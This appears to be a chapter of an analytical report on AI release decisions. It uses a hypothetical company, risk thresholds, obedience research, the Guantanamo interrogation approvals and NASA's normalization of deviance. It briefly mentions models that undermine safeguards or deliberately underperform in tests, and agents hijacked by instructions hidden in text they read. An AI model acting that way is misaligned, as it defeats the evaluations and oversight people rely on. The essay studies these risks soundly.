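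Outside review of Anthropic's reports, which is now compulsory in some cases, started as part of a pilot in which METR could read the passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report's section on automated research, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

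### One set of results, three verdicts

Whether a model passes can depend as much on the criterion as on the tests. Suppose Tarn has finished testing another model, and three of sixty attempts to get past its safeguards succeeded. Tarn's analysts estimate that releasing it would create a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 2,000 people. They also think it would help doctors save 40 lives a year. A rival's public model already creates the same risk, and Tarn's release would raise the combined risk only to 1 in 1,800, because most attackers would have used the rival's model anyway.

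| Criterion | What Tarn compares | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year | A risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the limit | Fail |
| Risk against benefit | One expected death a year against 40 lives saved | Pass |
| Comparison with the rival | An added risk of 1 in 18,000, below the limit | Pass |

Weighing risk against benefit has the advantage of counting the patients whom a refusal would harm, but the result depends on guesses about events that have never happened. If the attack would kill 200,000 people instead of 2,000, the expected deaths rise to 100 a year and the model fails. Weighing can also be stricter than the fixed threshold. For example, a toy chatbot with a 1 in 20,000 risk and no real benefit would pass the threshold but fail the weighing.

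The comparison with a rival looks reasonable when one company uses it, but much worse when a whole industry does. If five companies each add a risk of 1 in 18,000, every release passes, but together they add 1 in 3,600, nearly three times the limit. The total risk rises to about 1 in 1,300.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* favors a fixed limit, ideally one set by regulators. The US aviation regulator, for example, limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. When the paper came out in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. Without one, the risk a company accepts can keep rising as its models improve.

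The same paper proposes turning the limit into paired thresholds, one for what the model can do and one for how well the safeguards must then work. Tarn might require that once the model can help amateurs plan a biological attack, its safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to get past them. If three of sixty attempts succeeded, the safeguards would clearly fail. Even if all sixty failed, that wouldn't be enough to pass, because Tarn would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to be 95 per cent confident. If the safeguards can't meet their threshold, the company has to pause development until they do.

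### Who writes the evidence, and when it arrives

The people who understand a model best usually work for the company that wants to release it. Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot report inside Anthropic, and the internal reviewers were their coworkers. Their conclusions may still be right, and an outsider starting from nothing would probably miss more. But they decided which questions to ask and which evidence to describe, and a reviewer can overlook a question that nobody raised. OpenAI's plan to tie safety cases to performance reviews could push managers to fix problems early, but it could also reward them for producing a persuasive document.

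A launch date changes how people read the evidence. If Tarn has already told customers that the model arrives on Monday, a doubtful result on Friday has to be strong enough to justify cancelling the launch, whereas a month earlier it might have led to another test. Anthropic said it would publish its report on the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6 "shortly after" the model's launch. Anthropic had already prepared the report, so the approvers may well have read it in time, but public criticism would have come too late to influence them. Evidence also goes out of date while people write it up. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) came out on 28 October and relied mostly on evidence up to 20 August.

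Outsiders often can't check the judgement. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help attackers, but secrecy can also hide a weak argument. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups assess parts of its safety work. One, Apollo Research, can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Another, Transluce, can see safety case documents but can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

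Mowshowitz is kinder about Anthropic's August report, which he thinks revealed alarming things that the company didn't have to disclose. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says that praise depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst, and readers of the public version can't find out whether it did.

### Why developers resist fixed thresholds

Developers reply that the science isn't ready for fixed thresholds. OpenAI argues that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that the previous one didn't have. Evidence that was convincing for one generation of models may not be enough for the next. For example, a threshold based on Anthropic's tests of automated research would have become uninformative once the models became too capable for the tests.

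A framework can also leave out dangers that nobody knows how to measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds only for risks that met several criteria, including that they be measurable. It left models that undermine safeguards or deliberately underperform in tests as topics for research. An approver who looked only at the thresholds would have learned little about either danger.

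OpenAI's leaders have proposed that all developers prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a fixed, shared capability threshold, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They argue that common standards would stop cautious companies from losing ground to careless ones. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own values because they come from its internal code.

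The developers are probably right that nobody can yet calculate the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe as precisely as aviation calculates its risks. A real company's estimates might not be much better than Tarn's. But a company can set a fixed rule for what happens when it doesn't know the risk. OpenAI already does this during training. Help Net Security reports that its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely critical security violation is false. Tarn could refuse to launch any model until all sixty tests were complete. This would sometimes delay a harmless product, but its chief executive wouldn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe on a Friday evening.

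## How approval from above changes what people do and feel responsible for

Until Tarn's chief executive signs the exception on Friday, the engineers can argue about whether to launch. By Saturday they are working out how to limit the launch to a thousand customers, and an engineer with doubts has to reopen a question the chief executive has already decided. Yet nobody has learned anything new about the model, and the testers still have nineteen tests to run.

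Much of the research on how people respond to permission comes from harsh settings, including military prisons and laboratories where volunteers hurt strangers. Some of it depends on conditions that don't exist at an AI company.

### From permission to routine

In *The policy context of torture*, Kelman (2005) uses the term "crime of obedience" for an act that people commit on orders even though the wider community considers it illegal or immoral. He developed the idea with Lee Hamilton in work that began with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. An act can qualify without an explicit order if people have good reason to think their superiors expect it or will tolerate it.

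Ordinary people come to participate in harm by stages. A superior authorises the act, and subordinates stop treating it as a moral choice of their own. The organisation then turns the act into a job, with training, a fixed sequence of steps and its own jargon. Each person concentrates on doing a task well and has little occasion to ask what the tasks accomplish together. People also take part more readily if the victims seem to deserve no moral concern, which can happen once the authorities have labelled them enemies.

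Someone who joins at this point sees only a job with a written procedure, a training course and colleagues who are good at the work. Nobody has to persuade the newcomer that the method is acceptable, because nobody discusses whether it is any more.

Psychologists use the term "moral disengagement" for the mental habits that let people feel less responsible for harm. A person can displace responsibility onto whoever gave the order, or diffuse it among so many colleagues that no one's share feels large. People can also play down the harm or give it a milder name. At Tarn, "a launch with nineteen tests missing" might become "a risk-accepted launch", which makes it sound deliberate.

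An employee may also go along with colleagues without being ordered to. In *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, Hamilton and Sanders (1995) asked random samples of people in Washington, Moscow and Tokyo about four stories of wrongdoing in organisations. They varied whether the wrongdoer acted alone, obeyed a superior or conformed to what others were doing. The surveys measured how the public judges such people, so they can't show how employees behave. But the distinction between obeying and conforming is useful, since most of Tarn's engineers would never speak to the chief executive and would learn what is acceptable from the colleagues who sit near them.

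Kelman thinks subordinates and superiors both remain responsible, but for different things. Subordinates answer for what they do and the harm it causes. Superiors answer for the consequences of their policies and for checking how people further down carry them out. A superior usually can't use not knowing what subordinates were doing as an excuse, because knowing was part of the job.

### Handing over a decision, and the blame with it

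People do excuse others for a choice someone else made. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested this in *Shifting the Blame* with students in Zurich, who played in groups of four for 20 points worth three Swiss francs each. The first player could split the points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first two players and one each for the other two. The first player could also make the second player choose instead. One of the remaining two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

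The table shows the average number of points that players assigned as punishment after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Punishment of first player | Punishment of second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player handed over the choice, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| First player could only be fair or hand over, second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

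The first player avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by handing over the choice. The second player gained just as much from the unfair split when the first player chose it, but received only a small penalty. Outsiders might be similarly lenient towards Tarn staff who profited from a reckless launch that only the chief executive had approved.

The first players understood this advantage, and 56 per cent of them handed over the choice when punishment was possible, compared with 17 per cent when it was not. Delegating also earned them more in expectation, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five, and the punishers did not learn to blame delegators more.

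Bartling and Fischbacher suggest measuring responsibility by how much each person's action raised the chance of the bad outcome. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Tarn will release a dangerous model. The chief executive then hands the decision to a head of product who approves almost everything, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. When the head of product approves the launch, it rises to 100 per cent. The chief executive added 40 of the 80 percentage points, and so bears half the responsibility. This measure predicted the players' punishments better than measures based only on outcomes or intentions.

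When punishment was possible in the experiment, about 39 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split if the first player could delegate, and 38 per cent if not. Delegation changed who took the blame much more than it changed how often the split was unfair. But with only 36 groups in one version and 32 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The experiment also offers some support for making one person answer for a decision. When the first player couldn't delegate the choice, the threat of punishment reduced unfair choices from 65 per cent to 38 per cent. Those players knew whom the others would blame. An executive who expects an inquiry only in several years' time has a weaker reason to be careful.

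### Who feels like the author of an act

Blame from others is different from a person's own sense of having done something. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, under some conditions, most volunteers obeyed orders to inflict what they thought was serious harm on another person, who was an actor. But *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* points out that these experiments did not explain how an order changes moral behaviour.

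Later researchers have studied this question through people's sense of time. A volunteer presses a key, hears a tone and estimates the delay between them. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they have acted freely, so psychologists use these estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an action and its results. This method has an advantage over asking people whether they feel responsible, because they may give the answer that makes them look best.

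In *Only giving orders?*, volunteers who received orders judged the delay to be longer than volunteers who chose for themselves did, whether or not the key gave another person an electric shock. The people giving the orders made estimates that were no shorter than when the other person chose freely, even when they gave the orders by pressing a key themselves. If the measure is sound, an order can leave neither person feeling that they fully caused the result.

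That would be a problem for any company in which one person approves and another carries out the work. But estimating a short delay is very different from feeling guilty about a product launch. An engineer might judge the delay as longer after an order and still worry about the launch. Real decisions also take weeks, during which people can think about what they are doing. The results make it plausible that orders weaken the feeling of authorship, but they can't show how much this affects what employees do.

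### Fifteen techniques and one signature

In late 2002, American commanders at Guantanamo Bay, the naval base in Cuba where the military held suspected terrorists, wanted harsher ways to question prisoners. They took methods from SERE, a programme that prepares American troops for capture by subjecting them to stress positions, hooding, stripping and other abuse. Some of its methods came from Chinese interrogators, who had used them in the Korean War to get false confessions. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) used more than 200,000 pages of documents and over 70 interviews to establish what happened next.

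On 11 October the commander at Guantanamo asked for authority to use 18 interrogation techniques. His staff lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, wrote an opinion that they were legal. The army, navy, air force and marines all asked for further review, and all but the navy questioned whether some were legal. Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, began a review. She later said the chairman had told her that William Haynes, the Defense Department's general counsel, wanted her to stop. Neither man remembered this, but they did not dispute her account.

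On 27 November Haynes sent the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, a one-page memo recommending 15 of the 18 techniques. The memo did not address the services' legal concerns, although Haynes said he had raised legal concerns with Rumsfeld. Rumsfeld signed it on 2 December and added a handwritten note asking why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four hours when he stood for eight to ten hours a day.

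Haynes relied on Beaver's legal opinion, the only written one he could later cite. Beaver had counted on more experienced lawyers to review it, but they never did, and she was shocked that the department had relied on it. In hindsight, she thought others had avoided writing anything so that nobody could link them to the decision.

At Guantanamo, the signature quickly changed what people argued about. Timothy James, who led a team of criminal investigators opposed to the interrogation techniques, said his team knew from the signature that they had lost the battle. Army lawyers said they had tried to stop the authorisation and had been advised "not to question the settled decision further".

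Within two weeks, staff had drafted a procedure based on the premise that tactics used to break American trainees could also break real prisoners. Beaver suggested forbidding force to the head, to avoid injuries. Major Paul Burney, a psychiatrist, warned that the methods would be much more dangerous than at a SERE school and might strengthen prisoners' resistance. But he said he wasn't suggesting that the base abandon physical pressure altogether, and he recommended bringing in an experienced trainer. By trying to make the practice safer, both helped to plan something that military lawyers had recently warned might be a crime. James's investigators still objected to the whole idea.

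On 31 December, two Navy instructors showed about 24 staff how to slap prisoners and put them in stress positions. Two interrogators believed they could now use the techniques, while a third thought they were still waiting for approval. Three days later the new commander, Major General Geoffrey Miller, told the instructors he didn't want his staff to use the techniques, but some interrogators never heard this. Witnesses said nobody ever signed the draft procedure, though staff had already been taught the method.

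Interrogators began the harsh questioning of one prisoner, Mohammed al-Khatani, more than a week before Rumsfeld signed his approval. Pentagon lawyers had been asking the SERE trainers for information since December 2001. Obedience to a superior's orders therefore explains only part of what happened. Staff were already asking for permission, and some had started without it, partly because they felt pressure from above to be tougher.

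### How the techniques outlived their approval

Alberto Mora, the navy's top civilian lawyer, did the most to challenge the approval. He heard about it in mid-December because an investigator on the joint team had reported his concerns to the navy's investigative service as well as up the team's chain of command. Mora warned Haynes that some of the techniques could amount to torture. He left the meeting confident that Rumsfeld would suspend them, but learned in early January that Rumsfeld had not.

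On 15 January 2003 Mora sent Haynes a draft memo calling most of the techniques unlawful, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld had suspended them. Rumsfeld withdrew the authority to use them within hours. He had already been asking whether the Khatani interrogation should continue, so Mora's threat may not have been the only reason, but Mora's spoken objections had led only to four weeks of delay.

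Guantanamo stopped using the harsh techniques on Khatani the same day Rumsfeld withdrew his approval. The order stopped the practice among people who received it directly, but the approval had already spread beyond them. Someone had sent a copy of Rumsfeld's memo to Afghanistan, where Captain Carolyn Wood, an intelligence officer at Bagram Airfield, saw a slideshow listing the techniques that January. Nine days after the withdrawal, a military lawyer in Afghanistan recommended removing prisoners' clothing and discussed exploiting their fear of dogs.

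A special operations unit took an interrogation procedure from Afghanistan to Iraq. In the summer of 2003 Wood, who now ran interrogations at Abu Ghraib prison, obtained the unit's policy and proposed it to her superiors almost unchanged. In September the American commander in Iraq authorised stress positions, sleep management and dogs. He removed many of the harsh techniques a month later after lawyers objected, but the new policy was ambiguous about dogs. Late that year soldiers at Abu Ghraib stripped prisoners, put them in stress positions and used dogs to frighten them.

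The techniques spread without the precautions that had made them tolerable as training. SERE schools screen students medically and psychologically, limit how long instructors may use a technique and keep psychologists present. Students volunteer, and can say a phrase to make the instructor stop. Experienced instructors also use judgement, which is harder to put on a slide than a list of methods. Rumsfeld apparently gave no written guidance on how to apply the techniques to prisoners, who had no phrase to make them stop.

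The Senate Armed Services Committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval was "a direct cause" of abuse at Guantanamo, and that it influenced and contributed to abuse in Afghanistan and Iraq. The weaker wording for Afghanistan and Iraq makes sense because more people made decisions between his approval and the abuse there. In August 2003, staff at the American headquarters in Iraq asked units for a "wish list" of interrogation techniques and said that "the gloves are coming off". Officers also copied the same unusual techniques from one procedure into another, which is better evidence of influence than a general claim that leaders set the tone, though no inquiry can establish what would have happened without Rumsfeld's memo.

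Establishing this took years. Levin (2009), in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, told the Senate that the findings were a condemnation of senior officials who had tried to shift the blame onto low-ranking soldiers. Levin chaired the inquiry and was a political opponent of the Bush administration, but the behavior of the Zurich students helps explain why such an attempt might work. They mainly punished the last person to choose, who at Abu Ghraib was usually a soldier.

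### What the legal opinions did for those who relied on them

Justice Department lawyers made all this easier by redefining what was forbidden. In an August 2002 legal opinion, they argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. In March 2003 John Yoo, a lawyer in the same office, wrote that certain military interrogations fell outside the criminal laws, including the law against torture. He concluded that the department could not prosecute interrogators for methods that would otherwise be crimes.

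An interrogator who relied on these opinions no longer had to decide whether a method was torture, because an expert had already decided. The opinions also made prosecution seem less likely, and people act on that perception whether or not the opinions would protect them in court.

The opinions also helped officials win arguments inside the Pentagon. When Rumsfeld withdrew his approval, he set up a working group to review interrogation techniques. Haynes told the group to treat Yoo's opinion as authoritative, and the military lawyers who disagreed couldn't get their concerns into its report. The group recommended slapping, sleep deprivation and the removal of clothing. In April Rumsfeld authorised 24 techniques. He didn't mention many of the harshest, but he invited requests to use others on particular prisoners. In August he approved such a request for another prisoner, Mohamedou Ould Slahi.

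Withdrawing a legal opinion protects nobody if the people using it don't find out. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the office that had issued the opinions, withdrew Yoo's in December 2003. The agency that oversaw SERE training continued to plan support for interrogations, and the Senate Armed Services Committee couldn't tell whether the agency knew of the withdrawal.

Legal and technical advice let advisers and commanders each hold the other responsible for interrogation decisions. The SERE agency's commander, Colonel Randy Moulton, described his role as supplying a ranked list of effective techniques and letting "the lawyers and Combatant Commanders decide" which to use. In 2004 Captain Daniel Donovan, a lawyer at the command above Moulton's agency, warned that interrogators who went wrong would say the agency's experts had recommended what they did.

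A similar misunderstanding could easily arise at Tarn. Its lawyer might advise that no law forbids a launch with forty-one tests, and a manager might tell the engineers that "legal has cleared it". The engineers would then take the model to be safe, although the lawyer had only said that the launch was legal.

### Whether people obeyed or agreed

An important objection to the obedience account is that people often follow because they believe in the cause. If they think they are doing good, they don't need to suppress their conscience. Kelman accepts much of this. He argues that torturers can be eager and inventive, and that they often believe they are protecting their country in a struggle that matters more than their scruples. He still calls their behavior obedience, because they act with the authorities' support.

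Which motive is stronger matters when a superior withdraws permission. People who only obey can be expected to stop, but those who believe in the method may look for another way to use it. The evidence from 2003 fits both motives. Guantanamo stopped using the techniques on the day it received the order, but they continued elsewhere and the SERE agency remained keen to help. Many of those who carried on may not have known about the withdrawal, so their persistence isn't good evidence of belief.

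Loyalty to the military's purpose also seems to have given some people reasons to resist. Donovan, who served in the same war as Moulton, argued that simulated drowning was unworthy of the United States and would expose captured Americans to the same treatment. Colonel Steven Kleinman, a member of a team that the SERE agency sent to Iraq, intervened to stop abusive interrogations he witnessed.

An AI developer might have more trouble with its employees' beliefs than with their obedience. If Tarn's staff sincerely believe that the world will be safer with a careful company ahead of careless ones, they may see a delay as dangerous and the chief executive's exception as a service to humanity, even if nobody threatens them. A colleague who shares their goal will probably persuade them more easily than an outsider, perhaps by pointing out that a careful company is supposed to finish its tests.

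### What carries over to a software release

A software engineer is in a very different position from a soldier. Engineers can usually resign without facing a military court, though they may lose a lot of money. Kelman's account of dehumanisation mostly doesn't apply, because customers aren't enemies. An interrogator can see the prisoner suffering, whereas Tarn's engineers are taking a risk that may never harm anyone. If it does, the victims will probably be strangers.

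This uncertainty is the biggest obstacle to applying the experiments. The players in Zurich knew that the unfair split would hurt someone, whereas Tarn's engineers don't know whether the other nineteen tests would reveal a problem. The chief executive may also have information that the engineers lack. In a company where nobody can check everything, it can be sensible for employees to rely on an approver's judgement, but it is a mistake if the approver is relying on theirs, as Haynes relied on Beaver's.

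The shift from discussing whether to do something to discussing how to do it probably does carry over. A deadline and a reasonable wish to do the approved thing well are enough to cause it, without cruelty or fear. Tarn's safety staff might spend the weekend building better monitoring for the thousand customers. That would be useful, but it would leave them less time to argue for waiting, and by Monday they would have put their own effort into the launch.

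The copying is likely to be worse in software. An engineer on another project can paste Tarn's exception into a new launch document in seconds and leave out the limit of a thousand customers. If the chief executive later withdraws the original permission, the second team may never hear about it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers much more easily than it can find everyone who reused the reasoning behind the launch.

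Delegating a release decision should also shift at least some of the blame for it. A chief executive who can appoint someone else to decide on releases, as OpenAI's can, may do so for ordinary reasons such as expertise or lack of time. But the results in Zurich suggest that the chief executive could also avoid much of the blame for the most controversial releases by delegating them. Bartling and Fischbacher mention a consultancy that openly advertises a similar service. Its temporary executives make unpopular decisions and leave, so that the permanent leader can take over without being resented for them. A chief executive who picks and can dismiss the substitute would deserve more blame than a player in the experiment who delegates to a stranger, but the experiment doesn't show whether the public would agree.

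Naming a senior approver makes it clear who must explain a bad release, but it also gives everyone below a stronger reason to think the matter is settled. When interrogators in Afghanistan learned of the techniques, they also learned that the Defense Secretary himself had authorised them. At Tarn, an engineer might question a launch approved by a middle manager but not one approved by the chief executive, assuming that the chief executive must have seen the other nineteen results.

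## How repeated exceptions become the normal standard

Suppose Tarn launches its model after forty-one of the sixty tests and nobody gets hurt. When the next model is ready, the team remembers that forty-one were enough last time. That launch goes well too, and by the fourth model a manager who wants all sixty seems to be asking for something extra. If the testers then fall a little behind, they measure the shortfall from forty-one instead of sixty.

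The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, describes it as the step-by-step redefinition of something anomalous as normal. The people responsible study an unexpected result and judge it acceptable. When nothing bad happens, they compare the next result with the one they accepted instead of with the original standard. A slightly worse result then looks like a small step, and the cycle repeats.

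Repeated exceptions can become the normal standard without anyone being reckless. Vaughan linked this at NASA to production pressure and deference to hierarchy, but also to a culture of following rules. Staff can fill in every form correctly while accepting more and more risk.

### Six waivers for a rubber seal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in one of its two booster rockets failed. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the booster's steel segments, the second as a backup. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had expected hot gas would never touch either ring.

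The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed that the booster joint opened under pressure instead of closing. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, objected in writing. One memo in January 1979 called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable", and the commission found no reply. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody reported this at the senior review before the third flight, and Marshall didn't enter it in its problem-tracking system.

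A year later Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. The new classification conflicted with a NASA rule that most of the shuttle's systems must be able to survive a failure. NASA waived the rule in March 1983, days before the next launch. Two managers told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Many managers still believed that the backup would nearly always work, and some documents kept the old classification for years.

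After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. On this basis, NASA accepted damage that its designers had meant to rule out altogether.

In 1985 the calculation proved wrong. After a flight that April, engineers found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and that gas had then burned the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint in July. Under Marshall's definition, this should have prevented further flights until someone solved the problem or gave a sufficient reason to think it wouldn't recur.

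Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Although the constraint was a ban on flying, he told the commission that it meant presenting the data before each launch and checking that the latest damage was within past experience. NASA's rules required Marshall to report constraints to the managers above Mulloy, but those managers didn't know about this one.

He had a reason for continuing. He thought an earlier leak test had been too weak to reveal a ring that wasn't sealing, so Marshall had raised the test pressure. But the stronger test blew more holes in the putty that protected the rings. As the pressure went up in two steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent.

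In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, proposed closing the problem, although nobody had fixed it. He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing items off the list. When the Presidential Commission asked why he had proposed it, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 someone at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error and testified that he had waived the constraint for Challenger as well, but the commission found no record of a seventh waiver. The most senior officials approved the launch without knowing about the constraint or the six earlier waivers.

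### The foam on Columbia

NASA had also designed the shuttle's external fuel tank to shed no dangerous debris. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the shuttle Columbia, and NASA had to replace more than 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) cites photographic evidence that insulating foam came off the tank on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. The shuttles kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. After the Challenger accident, the shuttle programme's manager told the presidential commission that the handling of foam damage was an example of how well NASA managed risk.

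Some of the largest pieces came from a foam ramp where the tank joined the shuttle. After the first known loss from this ramp, in 1983, NASA recorded an anomaly, which meant someone had to resolve the problem or show that it was safe before the next launch. NASA closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without recording any correction to the foam. After another loss in 1992, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk", another decided that the loss of foam wasn't a safety issue, and the shuttle kept flying.

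NASA also classed foam damage as "in-family", a label for problems that staff had experienced, analysed and understood. It's much easier to show that a problem has happened before than that anyone understands it.

In October 2002 a piece of the fuel tank's foam ramp hit one of the boosters during the launch of Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly, as NASA had done after every earlier loss from the ramp that it had noticed. The programme's managers declined. They asked the tank's engineers to find the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November, and later moved the deadline past Columbia's flight in January 2003. NASA was now willing to fly twice before learning the cause, whereas in 1983 it had at least needed a written justification before flying again. Foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its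 way home, killing all seven people aboard.

### How little a run of successes proves

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette. Each safe flight made the next one look less risky, although it did nothing to reduce the risk.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If the chance of a loss on each flight is *p*, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12 per cent, which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk. The real risk may have been far lower, but 24 safe flights weren't enough to rule out a loss in roughly every eight or nine flights.

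| Uneventful trials in a row | 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 24 | 12 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |

The calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk and that one flight's result doesn't affect another's. The first assumption was badly wrong for Challenger, because rubber seals work less well in the cold and no shuttle had launched in such cold weather. The earlier flights were therefore even weaker evidence about that morning's launch than the 12 per cent suggests.

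It also matters which trials people count. Before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle had flown more than a hundred times, but NASA had noticed only four losses of foam from the ramp. Four harmless losses couldn't rule out a 53 per cent chance that the next would be fatal. This calculation treats every piece of foam as equally dangerous, which isn't true, but NASA would have needed to study what large pieces could do to make a better estimate.

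Small risks also add up. Suppose a company grants fifty exceptions, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. Each approver can correctly say that their exception has a 99 per cent chance of causing no serious harm, and may never learn about the other forty-nine. If all fifty rely on the same safeguard, they aren't independent. In the extreme case they all fail together or not at all, so the chance of any serious harm is only 1 per cent, but the company would face fifty failures at once.

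### Experiments on small steps

The shuttle accidents can't show whether people tolerated the damage because it grew slowly, since nobody can rerun the programme with damage that appears suddenly. Psychologists have tried to test this in laboratories, with mixed success.

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 volunteers to approve or reject estimates of the money in a jar that held about $10 in pennies. Volunteers earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved. Each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was wrong by more than 10 per cent. For half the volunteers, the estimates jumped to about $14 in the eleventh round. For the others, they rose to $14 by about 40 cents a round. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so volunteers had a small incentive to accept the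 exaggeration. Across this and three other studies, Gino and Bazerman reported that people were more likely to accept misconduct that had grown slowly, partly because they failed to notice it.

That finding is no longer reliable. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had helped repeat one of the studies, that the new study didn't confirm the original results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data for their joint papers came from.

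Welsh and colleagues (2015) studied people's own cheating instead. Volunteers solved problems for money and could exaggerate their scores, but hidden codes on the worksheets let the researchers identify who had lied. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people whose opportunities to cheat grew gradually cheated at twice the rate of the others. According to the researchers' figures, quoted by Big Think, 50 per cent of the gradual group cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60 per cent in the last, for $2.50 a problem. Only about 30 per cent cheated among people who had no chance to do so until the last round.

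Half the gradual group cheated at the first opportunity, so cheating in that group rose by only 10 percentage points. By the last round, its members had also learned that nobody seemed to be catching them, which may have mattered more than the size of the steps. NASA drew a similar lesson from its safe flights. But the volunteers knew they were lying, whereas the booster managers seem to have believed the shuttle was safe to fly. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about people who lower a safety standard in good faith.

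### Pressure to save time and money

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how work can drift towards danger even when everyone remains conscientious. An organisation can fail by overspending, overloading its staff or working unsafely. Managers push to cut costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of what is safe. People notice quickly when they exceed a budget or work too late, but they may not know where the safety limit is until an accident happens. Each shortcut can also be reasonable on its own, because other precautions are still in place.

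According to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, pressure to keep to the flight schedule made NASA managers more willing to accept parts that performed below specification, on the grounds that earlier flights had succeeded. Before Columbia's last flight, managers also wanted to complete a section of the International Space Station on time.

Software companies can lower a standard without anyone asking for an exception. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes a tool that many companies use for tests that sometimes pass and sometimes fail. The tool typically reruns a failed test and reports a pass if any attempt succeeds. When Luu asked colleagues from three companies what it did, they all guessed that it reported a failure if any attempt failed. If Tarn used this tool on its safeguard tests, a model that gave dangerous help twice and then refused once would pass.

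Luu also describes newcomers who are appalled by a bad practice, hear that everyone knows about it, get used to it, and then tell the next newcomer the same thing. These are anecdotes, but they suggest how a lower standard can outlast the people who first accepted it.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI products in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argues that vendors trust AI agents with more and more, and sometimes drop human checks, because nothing terrible has happened yet. An attacker can still hijack an agent by hiding instructions in text it reads. The programmer Simon Willison, who recommended the essay, wondered whether anyone would care until such an attack did real economic harm (Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

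Rehberger argues by analogy. He gives examples of risky products but doesn't measure whether vendors' standards have fallen. Still, a year without incidents may be even weaker evidence of safety for an AI product than it was for the shuttle, because an attacker can choose when to strike and target the weakest product, whereas the cold weather at Challenger's launch came by chance.

### Disasters are a biased sample

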